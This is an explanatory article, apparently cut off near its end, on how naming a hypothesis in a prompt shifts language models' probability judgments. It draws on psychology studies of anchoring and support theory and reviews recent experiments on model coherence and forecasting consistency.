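# How mentioning a hypothesis in a prompt shifts language model probability judgments

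## What it means for a prompt to shift a probability

A language model is a program that takes a passage of text, called the prompt, and produces words that could plausibly come next. People use these programs to judge how likely it is that a patient has a disease, that a government will fall by June, or that a piece of code contains a fault. The answer should depend on the evidence in the prompt, but it can also depend on which possibilities the prompt happens to mention.

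Suppose a patient has aching joints, tiredness and a rash across the cheeks. One doctor gives a language model these findings and asks, "What explains these symptoms?" Another gives it the same findings and asks, "How likely is it that this is lupus?" Lupus, a disease in which the immune system attacks the body's own tissue, fits these symptoms. If the model puts lupus at 20% for the first doctor and 45% for the second (invented figures), nothing about the patient explains the difference.

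Psychologists produced gaps like this in the probability judgments of students and physicians long before language models existed, and much of the research on models reuses their experiments.

### Getting a probability out of a model

The simplest way to get a probability from a language model is to ask for a percentage. Researchers call the written percentage verbalized confidence, to distinguish it from the probabilities the model computes for tokens, the words or pieces of words that make up its text. Before each new token, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A researcher can therefore ask "Is this lupus?", look up the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next token, and divide the "yes" probability by the sum of the two. A third method is to run the same prompt many times. The model normally picks each token partly at random, so the answers vary, and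 the researcher counts how many of, say, fifty runs give lupus as the answer.

These methods can disagree even when applied carefully. Suppose a model writes 45% for a viral infection and 30% for lupus when asked about each. When asked for the single best explanation, it may answer "viral infection" on nearly every run, so lupus scores close to zero by frequency. Counting answers measures how often a hypothesis ranks first, not how probable it is. Token probabilities describe the next word, so if the model would usually begin with "Possibly", then "yes" and "no" share a small remainder that may not mean much. If the model reasons in writing before it answers, the reasoning has often already settled the answer, and the probability of "yes" is close to 0 or 1. Written percentages tend to cluster at round values.

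Many experiments record only whether the model's answer was correct, or whether it was yes or no, rather than probabilities. This can hide a large shift, since a move from 55% to 90% leaves the answer at yes, or exaggerate a tiny one, since a move from 49% to 51% changes the answer from no to yes.

### The mention effect

The mention effect is the change in a model's probability for a hypothesis when the prompt mentions the hypothesis but is otherwise unchanged. Measuring it requires two prompts that differ only in the mention, the same method of reading the probability for both, and enough runs to average out random variation.

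By that standard, the two doctors' questions make a poor experiment, because they differ in more than the word "lupus". One asks for an explanation and the other asks for a likelihood. Nor can anyone ask for the probability of lupus without mentioning it, but researchers have several ways around this. They can end both prompts with the same question about lupus and add an earlier mention to only one. They can ask an open-ended question that requests a list of causes with percentages, then check the figure for lupus. Or they can ask about each rival diagnosis separately and see whether the probabilities add up to more than 100%.

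A prompt can mention a hypothesis in four ways:

- as the claim to judge: "How likely is it that this is lupus?"
- as an option in a list: "Is this lupus, a viral infection, rosacea or something else?"
- through a number: "Is the chance of lupus above or below 90%?"
- as an assertion with a source: "The referring doctor thinks this is lupus."

A sensible reader of a prompt should move toward the opinion of a referring doctor who has examined the patient, but not toward a percentage that somebody made up, because it contains no information. A mention effect is therefore not necessarily an error. Suggestibility, a model's tendency to give a claim more credence because the claim appears in its prompt, also describes behaviour, and whether it does harm depends on where the claim came from.

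### Rules that a set of probabilities should obey

Often nobody knows the right probability, so researchers check whether a model's answers are coherent, meaning that together they follow the rules of probability. These checks rely mainly on three of those rules.

The probabilities of an event and its complement must add up to 100%, so if lupus has a probability of 30%, "not lupus" has 70%. The same holds for the probabilities of all the outcomes in a partition, which is a set of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. A narrower event can never be more probable than a broader one that contains it. Lupus is an autoimmune disease, so "an autoimmune disease" must be at least as probable as "lupus". People break even this last rule. *Quantum Probability Explanations for Probability Judgment 'Errors'* (Busemeyer, Franco and Pothos, 2018) describes a study in which people looked at a photograph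 of an Alpine scene and rated it more likely to come from Switzerland than from Europe.

All three rest on a simpler requirement, that two descriptions of the same event should get the same probability. A model that answers 50% to every yes-or-no question satisfies the complement rule, so passing the tests is little evidence that a model's probabilities are accurate. If a model fails a test, at least one of its answers must be wrong, but the test doesn't show which one.

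### An arbitrary number

*Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1974) describes the best-known experiment on how an arbitrary number shifts people's estimates. Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune in front of their subjects to get a number between 0 and 100, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25% in the group that got 10 and 45% in the group that got 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the difference. Tversky and Kahneman called this effect anchoring, in which people start from the number they are given and adjust too little.

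The anchoring index puts such results on a common scale by dividing the gap between the estimates by the gap between the anchors. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and 1 means people copied them. Here the index is 20 points over 55, or about 0.36.

The UN question asks for a percentage that isn't a probability, but Brewer, Chapman and colleagues (2007) used the same design with a probability in *The Influence of Irrelevant Anchors on the Judgments and Choices of Doctors*. They mailed Iowa physicians the case of a 32-year-old woman who might have a pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, and 191 replied. Half first said whether the chance of an embolism was above or below 1%, and the other half whether it was above or below 90%. Their own estimates then averaged 23% and 53% respectively, an index of 0.34. Telling some of the physicians that a patient advocacy group would review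 their answers made no difference to the anchor's effect.

However, the treatment plans were the same in both groups, even though their probability estimates differed by thirty points. Brewer and colleagues found the same pattern in a companion experiment with HIV-positive patients, who judged a partner's risk of infection at 43% or 64% depending on the anchor but recommended much the same action either way. These data do not support the assumption that a shift in probability also shifts the decision.

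Anchoring in people has held up, although many other famous findings in psychology have failed to replicate. *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 measured effects, puts the average at 0.825 standard deviations, which is large even after a correction for journals' tendency to publish positive results. There is more doubt about the conditions under which anchoring occurs. The effect weakens or disappears when people see a number but don't have to compare anything with it. An earlier version of the analysis, *50 Years of Anchoring*, also lists random numbers, incentives and knowledge of the subject among the conditions with reduced or null effects. This seems hard to reconcile with the wheel of fortune experiment, where the number was visibly random and the effect persisted even when people were paid for accuracy.

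Psychologists also can't say with much confidence who is prone to anchoring. *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable* (Röseler, Weber and colleagues, 2024) bases its conclusion on more than 50,000 anchored estimates. Anchoring appears reliably in comparisons between groups, but it works poorly as a measure of how individuals differ.

### Naming the cases: support theory

Numbers are a special kind of mention. For the more ordinary kind, where the wording simply names a possibility, the standard account is support theory, which Tversky and Koehler set out in *Support Theory* (1994). Its starting point is that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events and not to the events themselves. Each description A has a support s(A), the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for it, and the judged probability of A against an alternative B is

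P(A rather than B) = s(A) / (s(A) + s(B)).

Suppose lupus has a support of 2 and "something else" has a support of 3. The judged probability of lupus is then 2/5, or 40%. If we replace "something else" with "a viral infection, rosacea, a drug reaction or something else", the event is the same, but the longer description brings more evidence to mind and its support rises to, say, 6. The probability of lupus drops to 2/8, or 25%. Replacing a general description with a list of specific cases is called unpacking. Unpacking the hypothesis being judged raises its probability instead. If "an autoimmune disease" has a support of 2 against 3, its probability is 40%, but this rises to 50% if describing it as "lupus, rheumatoid arthritis or another autoimmune disease" increases its support to 3.

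Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, found the pattern in hospital doctors at Stanford who assessed the case of a young woman with abdominal pain. Some doctors divided 100% among gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above". Others had a longer list that also included appendicitis, a kidney infection and pelvic inflammatory disease. Doctors with the short list gave gastroenteritis 31%, while those with the long list gave it 16%. They gave everything other than gastroenteritis and ectopic pregnancy a total of 50% with the short list and 69% with the long one.

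The theory also predicts that when people judge each outcome of a partition separately, their probabilities add up to more than 100%, which is called subadditivity. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, describe the unnamed outcomes as together having only a fraction w of the support they would have if listed individually. Suppose four diagnoses each have a support of 2, and w is one half. When a question names one diagnosis, the other three together have a support of 3 instead of 6, so the named diagnosis gets a probability of 2/(2 + 3), or 40%. The same is true of each diagnosis, so the four judgments add up to 160%.

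The real figure can be very close to that. Redelmeier and colleagues gave 52 physicians in Tel Aviv the case of a man admitted with a heart attack and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in hospital to survival beyond ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%.

Medical students in Toronto judged either a man's chance of surviving his hospital stay or his chance of dying during it. Their answers averaged 78% and 21%, which add up to 99%. If people simply inflated the probability of whatever a question asks about, the total would have been above 100%. With only two outcomes, naming one effectively names the other, and the inflation disappears. The result also counts against the more charitable explanation that respondents take the question as a hint that the outcome is likely.

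Unlike an anchor, a list of diagnoses changed what people wanted to do. Students read about a woman with long-standing lupus who had come in with fever and a headache. When the text mentioned sinusitis as one of many possible diagnoses, 20% would have ordered a head scan. When it mentioned sinusitis along with four more serious conditions, 32% would have. Perhaps naming a disease gives people a reason to act that a bare number doesn't, but the two experiments differ in too many other ways to tell.

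### When naming a case lowers the estimate

Unpacking an event by naming an example of it can lower the event's judged probability. This contradicts support theory as Tversky and Koehler first stated it, which says that unpacking can only raise the probability or leave it unchanged. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, described a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals and asked students how likely she was to hate some types of pets. Other students were asked about "tarantulas or some other types of pets", which names a typical example, or "horses or some other types of pets", which names an untypical one. Across a set of such items, the average judgment was 56.2 for the plain description, 57.3 with a typical example and 44.6 with an untypical one.

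In another condition of that experiment, which is directly relevant to prompts, students memorised a word list containing the untypical example and then answered the plain question. Their average was 55.0, no different from that of people who had never seen the word. This suggests that having "horses" in mind doesn't change a judgment unless the word is part of what people are judging. But the experiment was small, with seven usable items, so this null result is suggestive at best.

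Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, confirmed the main pattern. In one of their examples, people judged death from "pneumonia, diabetes, cirrhosis, or any other disease" less likely than death from "a disease". Their explanation is that the named diseases replace the ones people would have thought of unprompted, which lowers the overall judged probability if the named diseases are unlikely causes of death.

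Other kinds of detail can move an estimate in an unexpected direction. In *The Unlikelihood Effect*, Karmarkar and Kupor told people that they had a 58% chance of catching an infection from a flea bite. Adding the smaller probability for each of seven kinds of flea made the infection seem less likely, even though the 58% total was still shown. Adding implausible alternatives to a list can also make the leading option seem more likely. In *The Dud-Alternative Effect in Likelihood Judgment*, Windschitl and Chambers asked people how likely it was that pizza had won a survey of children's favourite dinners. People gave higher ratings when eggplant parmesan and grilled fish were also listed. This effect appeared reliably on verbal scales and in bets but not when people answered in numbers, so whether an effect appears can depend on the answer format.

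### Noise as a rival explanation

Subadditivity can arise even if naming a hypothesis has no special effect. In *Surprisingly Rational*, Costello and Watts (2012) assume that people estimate a probability P by counting remembered cases and misread each case with a small probability d. The average estimate is then P + d − 2dP, which pulls answers toward 50%. If d is 10%, four outcomes with true probabilities of 25% get average estimates of 30% each, which add up to 120%. The average estimates for an event and its complement still add up to 100%, because the errors cancel.

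That reproduces the general pattern in the heart attack case, but not its size. The formula gives a total of 164% over four outcomes only if d is 32%, and then no average estimate can fall below 32%, yet the Tel Aviv physicians put death in hospital at 14%. Noise of this kind could still explain smaller excesses, and a model's written percentages also vary from run to run. A set of answers that adds up to 110% is therefore weak evidence of a mention effect. Comparing two prompts that differ only in whether they mention the hypothesis is a better test.

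## Asking a model how likely a named claim is

Researchers can ask a model how likely each of several rival claims is, one at a time, and add up its answers to get the total confidence, T. If exactly one of the claims must be true, a T above 1 means the answers are incoherent, but T alone isn't enough to identify the cause.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, hypothesise that models are suggestible, most of all on subjects they know little about. In their example, a model that doesn't know who the South Korean actor Kang Ji-hwan is might give 60% to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, so their probabilities should add up to at most 100%, but these add up to 120%.

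Wang and Stengel-Eskin don't think this is necessarily irrational. Each prompt suggests that somebody thought its particular year worth asking about, a clue the other prompt lacks. With nothing else to go on, a model might reasonably give that clue some weight. Each answer could then be sensible given its own prompt, but a user who asks both questions still gets probabilities that add up to 120%.

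### A shared bias factor

Wang and Stengel-Eskin turn the hypothesis into a simple model:

reported confidence = bias factor × underlying confidence.

The underlying confidence is what the model would report if the mention had no influence, and nobody can observe it directly. One approach is to assume that the underlying confidences are coherent and that rival answers to the same question share one bias factor, because the model relies on the same small body of knowledge for all of them.

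Suppose Kang could only have been born in one of three years, and the underlying confidences are 50%, 30% and 20% (invented figures). A bias factor of 1.6 raises the reported figures to 80%, 48% and 32%. These add up to 160%, so T is 1.6, the same as the bias factor. Dividing each reported figure by T therefore recovers the underlying confidence, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin test a remedy based on this.

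However, a reported confidence can't exceed 100%, so a factor of 1.6 is possible only if no claim has an underlying confidence above 62.5%. A large factor therefore requires the model to be uncertain. This agrees with the hypothesis, but it also means that part of the link between uncertainty and high totals comes from the 100% limit.

### Total confidence when the model is right and when it is wrong

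To check whether T is higher where a model knows less, Wang and Stengel-Eskin ran a preliminary study on Qwen3-8B, a small model that anyone can download and run. For each of 1,000 trivia questions from the TriviaQA dataset, they used a search procedure to find ten answers that the model was likely to write. They asked about each answer in a separate prompt and recorded the token probability of "yes". A second, smaller model identified answers that repeated each other or didn't contradict the main answer, and these counted for less in the total. With ten answers, T could be anywhere between 0 and 10.

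They had no direct measure of what the model knew, so they used whether its main answer was correct as a proxy. If the model was suggestible, T should be higher for the questions it got wrong. If it could recognise when it didn't know the answer, T should be close to 1 for the questions it got right and close to 0 for the questions it got wrong, where it would reject every candidate. If its mistakes were firmly held misconceptions, T should be about the same for both groups.

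The result was mixed but favoured suggestibility. Totals for the wrongly answered questions ranged from near 0 to very high, but their mean and median were both higher than for the correctly answered questions. Wang and Stengel-Eskin found the same trend in GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions designed to be hard for leading models, and in claims from biographies written by models.

Some individual totals are far above 1. One question asked what a character in the film *The Living Daylights* kept in her cello case. Qwen3-8B gave 100% to a gun, 100% to a bomb, 100% to a stash of drugs and 99% to a jar of pickles. It didn't rate every answer as likely, giving only 12% to a jar of honey and 1% to a pair of binoculars, but its total across all the answers tested was 5.91. GPT-4.1 did worse on the number of years that Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. Asked separately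 about every number from one to ten, it wrote 100% for eight of them and 80% for the other two. Wang and Stengel-Eskin selected these examples as illustrations, so they don't show what is typical.

Whether a model answers correctly is only a rough measure of whether it knows the answer. A model that is unsure can still guess correctly, which may be why many correctly answered questions also had totals above 1. A model can also be sure of a false answer. Both cases should make the "right" and "wrong" groups look more alike, so they are unlikely to have created the difference between them.

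A bigger problem is that the groups contain different questions. For an easy question, most of the ten candidates are probably clear mistakes, while for a hard one they may all look plausible. The study also doesn't measure a mention effect directly, because every prompt named the claim to be judged. A model could produce the same totals by overestimating the probability of any claim it can't rule out, whether or not it treats the mention as evidence.

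### The Bayesian Sampler

A rival account, the Bayesian Sampler, explains probability totals above 1 without assuming suggestibility. In *Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) borrowed it from research on human judgment.

Suppose the underlying probability of an event is θ. The judge calls N cases to mind, and x of them favour the event. Reporting x/N would be risky with so few cases, so the judge mixes in a prior, a starting assumption worth β imaginary cases in favour and β against. The judgment is then (x + β) / (N + 2β). On average x equals Nθ, so the expected judgment is

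(Nθ + β) / (N + 2β).

With N = 10 and β = 1, an event with a probability of 20% gets an average judgment of 3/12, or 25%, and one with a probability of 80% gets 9/12, or 75%. Judgments move toward 50%, whereas a bias factor above 1 would raise both the 20% and the 80%.

Now take n exclusive and exhaustive outcomes. Their values of θ add up to 1, and each judgment adds another β to the numerator, so

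T = (N + nβ) / (N + 2β).

With the same N and β, the estimates for two outcomes sum to 12/12, or 1, and the estimates for five sum to 15/12, or 1.25. The excess comes from using the same prior for every question, regardless of how many outcomes there are.

The sampler can also explain why T is higher when a model knows less. If a model that knows less recalls fewer cases, N falls and the prior gets more weight. With ten candidates, T rises from 1.67 to 3 when N falls from 10 to 2. Either suggestibility or the sampler could therefore explain the preliminary study's results.

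The sampler also predicts the same averages as the account in which people misread remembered cases with a small probability d, if d = β / (N + 2β). Zhu and Griffiths accept that their data don't separate the two. They prefer the sampler because of a mathematical argument that a model trained to predict the next word is implicitly doing Bayesian inference. They present the link as a conjecture, and it relies on a simplifying assumption that they concede may not strictly hold for individual tokens.

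The evidence came from GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and two versions of Llama 2, all now old models. The models judged the probability of single and combined events, such as rain and cold on a random day in England. Their answers were close to coherent where the formula implies that the priors cancel out. The errors were larger where one prior is left over, and larger still where two are. The larger model in each family made smaller errors.

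### A claim and its negation

The accounts predict different totals when a researcher asks separately about a claim and its negation. If a bias factor of 1.5 multiplies both answers, underlying confidences of 40% and 60% become 60% and 90%, so T, their sum, is 1.5. In the sampler and in support theory, T is 1 because there are only two outcomes.

In *Beyond Calibration*, Li, He and Li (2026) asked such pairs of questions, along with questions about three exclusive labels. They tested Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability instead of text, and Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary open-weight language model. In 100 of the 160 items, the models judged whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. In the other 60, they judged whether passages from a medical study supported a yes answer, a no answer or neither. Every prompt stated that exactly one of the three labels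 applied, and each question went to the model separately.

| | T for a label and its negation | T for all three labels |
|---|---|---|
| Shared bias factor of 1.14 | 1.14 | 1.14 |
| Bayesian Sampler | 1 | above 1 |
| Jev | 1.05 | 1.14 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, token probabilities | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, written percentages | 1.05 | 1.03 |

Jev's excess was larger for three labels than for two statements, which the sampler predicts but a shared factor doesn't. However, the match with the sampler depends on the question's wording. Jev gave each label 38% on average, so the sampler predicts an average of 62% for the complement. Jev's average was 62% when the question described the complement as "either" of the other two labels, but 67% when the question used "not".

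Unpacking "not X" into "Y or Z" lowered Jev's probabilities by five points and Qwen's token probabilities by six, which also contradicts support theory. Jev's average error on a label and its negation was about five times what run-to-run variation would produce, so such variation can't explain its incoherence either.

Qwen's token probabilities don't fit any of the accounts. They were too low for both sets of questions, and in 196 of 480 pairs the model leaned toward "no" for both a statement and its negation. A bias factor below 1 would match the averages, but it would mean that naming a claim makes the model less confident in it. The factor would also have to be shared, and it wasn't. The model gave an average probability of 0.11 that the second sentence followed from the first and 0.42 that it didn't, a total of 0.53, while the average error in T was only about 0.1 for the question of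 whether the sentences contradicted each other.

When the same model wrote percentages instead, its probabilities for a label and its negation added up to slightly more than 100%. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that incoherent answers only show that the model's beliefs are incoherent, the method of reading them is unfaithful, or both. Here, the method must be at least part of the problem.

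These results are evidence against a single factor that applies equally to all related claims. They are weaker evidence against suggestibility, because the prompt contained the information the models needed, and Wang and Stengel-Eskin expect the largest effect when a model has little relevant information.

### Totals that the sampler can't reach

In the sampler, the average total for four outcomes can't exceed 200%, because even a judge that recalls no cases answers 50% for each outcome.

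Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, tested six open-weight models on multiple-choice exam questions with four options. In separate prompts, they put forward each option as the answer and asked how confident the model was that it was correct. When the prompts presented the answers as the user's, T, the sum of the four confidences, averaged between 135% and 243% across the models, depending on the confidence measure. When the prompts presented the same answers as the model's own, T averaged between 198% and 315%.

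The sampler's answers could average more than 50% if its prior contained more imaginary cases in favour of a claim than against it. But its probabilities for a claim and its negation would then also add up to more than 1, so it would no longer make the prediction that distinguished it from a shared bias factor. Some tendency to accept whatever claim appears in the prompt therefore seems hard to avoid for these models.

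All four options appeared in every prompt, so merely seeing an option's words can't explain the high totals. The prompts differed in which option they put forward as the answer. This resembles the experiment in which memorising the word "horses" made no difference to people's judgments unless the question itself included it.

Models were also 16 to 27 points more confident, on average, when the answer appeared to be their own than when it appeared to be the user's. For GPT-5.2, the difference was 8 to 22 points. If the high totals came mainly from deference to the user, models should have been more confident in the user's answers. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues suggest that the model treats having given an answer as a sign that it was a good one.

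### GPT-5 compared with people

Most of the models above are small or old, and stronger ones can be far more coherent. In *Divergent patterns of probabilistic reasoning in humans and GPT-5*, Imannezhad, Pothos and Wills (2026) gave GPT-5 an experiment that 553 Americans had completed shortly before the 2020 presidential election. Participants estimated the probability that Trump or Biden would win particular states and combinations of states. The researchers ran GPT-5 once for each person, telling it to answer as someone of the same age, gender, education and home state.

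The probabilities of a Trump win and a Biden win in the same state should add up to almost exactly 100%. People's totals were off by 25 percentage points on average, and GPT-5's by less than a hundredth of a point. The medical students' average total of 99% is consistent with large individual errors, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. For the four possible combinations of winners in two states, people's totals were off by an average of 125 points, and GPT-5's by a tenth of a point.

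GPT-5 did less well on the conjunction fallacy, which means judging that two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. It made this error in 18.8% of its judgments about combinations, compared with 58.5% for people. The rate fell to 12.9% when Imannezhad and colleagues asked about unnamed candidates in the 2028 election instead, so knowing who won in 2020 doesn't explain the model's advantage.

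However, GPT-5 may have produced the near-perfect totals by subtraction. It had access to its last seven answers, and the six questions about single states came first, so its figure for Trump in Ohio may already have been available when it estimated Biden's chances there. The conjunction fallacy involves comparing answers from different parts of the experiment, and the earlier ones were often no longer available. This might be why the fallacy persisted, but Imannezhad and colleagues didn't vary how many earlier answers the model had access to.

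Other recent models rarely commit the conjunction fallacy. *OptimismBench* (2026) found rates on English questions of 0% for Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, 5% for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 10% for Mistral Large. GPT-5 was tested on different questions, so these rates don't show that the other models are more coherent.

### The law of total probability

A model that can't see its earlier answers can't make them agree by subtraction. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, put every question in a separate prompt and tested seven frontier models on the law of total probability,

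P(X) = Σ P(z) P(X | z),

where the sum runs over the possible states z of something that the model has to infer.

In one item, several newspapers have reported on whether a textile plant will close, and the prompt gives their track records. One of them, the *Gazette*, is either careful or careless. Given the records, the correct probability that it is careful is 25.8%. The plant has an 11.4% chance of closing if the *Gazette* is careful and a 37.4% chance if it is careless. The overall probability that the plant will close is therefore 0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374, or 30.7%. Potash asked the models for each of these probabilities and compared their direct answer about the plant with the figure calculated in the same way from their other answers.

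The table gives the gaps in log-odds, where 0.1 is about 2.5 percentage points for probabilities near 50%. Potash also asked some questions in three wordings to separate unstable answers from inconsistent ones. The second column estimates the gap that remains after removing variation between wordings. This estimate gives extra weight to large gaps, so it can exceed the value in the first column. A positive lean means the direct answer was higher than the weighted average.

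| Model | Average gap | Gap that persists across wordings | Lean |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.01 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.12 | 0.00 | +0.01 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 0.15 | 0.27 | +0.08 |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.21 | 0.21 | +0.05 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.26 | 0.28 | −0.11 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.26 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 0.37 | 0.35 | +0.14 |

For the two best models, the average gap was less than two percentage points. Gemini and GLM look equally incoherent in the first column, but most of GLM's gap came from instability in its answers, which averaging over several runs would reduce. More of Gemini's gap persisted however Potash worded the question. The second column's estimates are imprecise because they come from only 57 items.

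The direct answer was lower than the weighted average in some models and higher in others, which is evidence that naming a possibility does not inflate every answer by the same factor. If naming had that effect, the weighted average would contain the factor twice, once in P(z) and once in P(X | z). The direct answer would contain it only once, so it would be lower in every model.

The models also passed the simpler test of whether their probabilities for the possible states added up to 1, with a median error of at most 0.02 for every model. Most of these checks involved only two states, for which the sampler also predicts a total of 1. One group of items had three states, each a possible fault in a pump.

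Within each model, items with larger gaps tended to have larger errors in the direct answer, with rank correlations between 0.40 and 0.62. But a large gap didn't show which figure was more accurate. Among the items with large gaps, the weighted average was closer to the truth than the direct answer 64% of the time for Gemini and 28% of the time for Haiku.

Wang and Stengel-Eskin expect suggestibility to be strongest when the question is about an obscure subject and the prompt contains no evidence. Potash's prompts supplied the evidence, and Imannezhad and colleagues asked about a famous election, so neither study tested this case.

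## How question wording and listed options change forecasts

A typical forecasting system receives a question whose answer it cannot look up, the rules for deciding whether the answer is yes or no, the date of the forecast and the date by which the question resolves. It searches the news and then gives a probability. Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) built such a system on GPT-5.1 in *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*. Its search excludes prediction markets and returns only articles from before the question's release. Along with its probability, the model gives up to five reasons for "yes" and up to five for "no".

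Each question names one outcome, such as "Will Ruiz win the election?" This format makes scoring easy because the outcome is either 1 or 0. The Brier score is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so perfect forecasts score 0 and a constant 50% scores 0.25. The format also lets a benchmark mix questions about elections and share prices. ForecastBench, the benchmark that Yuan and colleagues used, takes its yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and from datasets such as economic statistics.

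The drawback is that Ruiz's rivals appear in the prompt only if the search results mention them. A system that has to forecast Ruiz's chances will also probably search for news about Ruiz, so naming a candidate can change the evidence as well as the wording. The mention effect covers only the wording, because it assumes that the rest of the prompt stays the same.

Some forecasting prompts list every outcome. The one in *AlphaBet* (2026) also requires the probabilities to add up to 1. The one in *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) tells the model not to invent other outcomes but doesn't mention the total. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025) separately scores whether the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes add up to 1, within a tolerance.

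### Three questions about one election

Suppose Ruiz, Okafor and Lind are the only candidates. A forecaster asked about each one separately gives them a 55%, 40% and 30% chance of winning (invented figures). Any of these might be reasonable alone, but they add up to 125%.

If the forecaster bet at those odds, it would pay $1.25 for three tickets that together return exactly $1. Philosophers call a set of bets with a guaranteed loss a Dutch book. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) uses Dutch books to test models on ForecastBench questions, asking related questions first in separate chats and then together in one.

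The excess also makes the forecasts less accurate. Subtracting a third of it from each forecast gives 46.7%, 31.7% and 21.7%, which lowers the sum of the three squared errors by 0.021, whoever wins. In general, if the forecasts for n exclusive and exhaustive outcomes add up to T, subtracting (T − 1)/n from each reduces the summed squared error by (T − 1)²/n.

That guarantee applies only to the three forecasts together. If Ruiz wins, lowering Ruiz's 55% makes that forecast worse. Researchers can't detect the excess with a benchmark that asks only about Ruiz, so they have to write the missing questions themselves.

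### Ten consistency checks

Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, tested whether forecasts from models that are now old were logically consistent. They started with 242 questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and 1,000 questions based on news articles. They used GPT-4o to combine these into sets of logically related questions, and each forecaster answered every question separately.

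The table gives their ten rules, where A, B and C are events. The third column shows how often o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, broke each rule on the sets built from the forecasting sites. The last column gives the correlation across forecasters between violations of the rule and the Brier score, first for the forecasting sites and then for the news questions. A positive correlation means that less consistent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

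| Check | Rule | o1-mini failures | Correlation with Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | P(A) + P(not A) = 1 | 58% | 0.60, −0.36 |
| Paraphrase | P(A) = P(A in other words) | 56% | 0.57, 0.13 |
| Consequence | P(A) ≤ P(B) if A implies B | 27% | 0.51, 0.21 |
| And-or | P(A) + P(B) = P(A or B) + P(A and B) | 65% | 0.20, 0.02 |
| And | P(A and B) is at most the smaller of P(A) and P(B), and at least P(A) + P(B) − 1 | 24% | 0.68, 0.54 |
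| Or | P(A or B) is at least the larger of P(A) and P(B), and at most P(A) + P(B) | 48% | 0.14, −0.24 |
| But | P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B and not A) | 60% | 0.20, 0.63 |
| Conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) = P(A and B) | 41% | 0.92, 0.71 |
| Chained conditional | P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B) = P(A and B and C) | 30% | 0.78, 0.75 |
| Expected evidence | P(A) = P(A given B) × P(B) + P(A given not B) × P(not B) | 47% | 0.20, −0.11 |

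To measure the size of a violation, Paleka and colleagues treat forecasts as prices that a trader can move. Moving the price of an event from F to p earns log(p/F) if the event happens and log((1 − p)/(1 − F)) if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives a claim 50% and its negation 60%. A trader who moves these prices to 45% and 55% earns about 0.01 whatever happens. If the two forecasts are a and b, the largest profit that a trader can guarantee is

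−2 log(√(a(1 − b)) + √((1 − a)b)).

A check fails if the guaranteed profit is at least 0.01. An inconsistency of the same size yields a larger profit when forecasts are near 0% or 100%. Forecasts of 89% and 1% that should add up to 100% also fall ten points short, but the profit is more than five times as large. A second score is based on a hypothetical coherent forecaster that simulates the future many times and counts how often each event happens. It measures how many standard deviations the real forecasts lie from what that forecaster would give.

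Rewording a question moved o1-mini's answer past the failure threshold about as often as asking the opposite question did. Most of its negation failures may therefore reflect unstable answers rather than an effect of naming one side.

When all ten rules were combined, the correlation between inconsistency and the Brier score was 0.62 for the forecasting sites and 0.49 for the news questions, or 0.85 and 0.66 with the second score. Part of this is just that better models do better at everything. But errors on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, had correlations of only 0.55 and 0.38 with the Brier score, so consistency seems to provide some further information about forecasting skill. However, adjusting GPT-4o-mini's forecasts to satisfy particular rules didn't reliably make them more accurate.

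None of the ten rules tests whether probabilities sum to 1 across a partition of three or more outcomes. This is an important gap for studying the effect of naming outcomes, because support theory and the Bayesian Sampler predict a sum above 1 in that case. Both scores also measure the size of a violation but not its direction.

### GPT-5.1 on ForecastBench

Yuan and colleagues did test such partitions. Their test set has 243 questions from prediction markets and 1,344 from datasets, all released between May and July 2026. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote related questions for each: its negation, a series of broader or narrower events and, where possible, the other outcomes in a partition of at least three. Another model checked the logic and approved 369 partitions. GPT-5.1 forecast every question separately.

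Before a separately trained model reconciled the forecasts, the negation error was 0.047 and the partition error was 0.224. Both are averages of (T − 1)², where T is the total probability, which should equal 1. Their square roots give root-mean-square misses of 22 and 47 percentage points. This measure gives large misses extra weight, so the plain averages could be considerably lower. Violations were small when one event contained another. The narrower event's probability exceeded the broader one's by an average of 1.9 percentage points per step, counting steps in the right order as zero.

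The two sources of questions differ a lot:

| Source | Typical miss, negation pairs | Typical miss, partitions |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction markets | 28 points | 35 points |
| Datasets | 13 points | 57 points |

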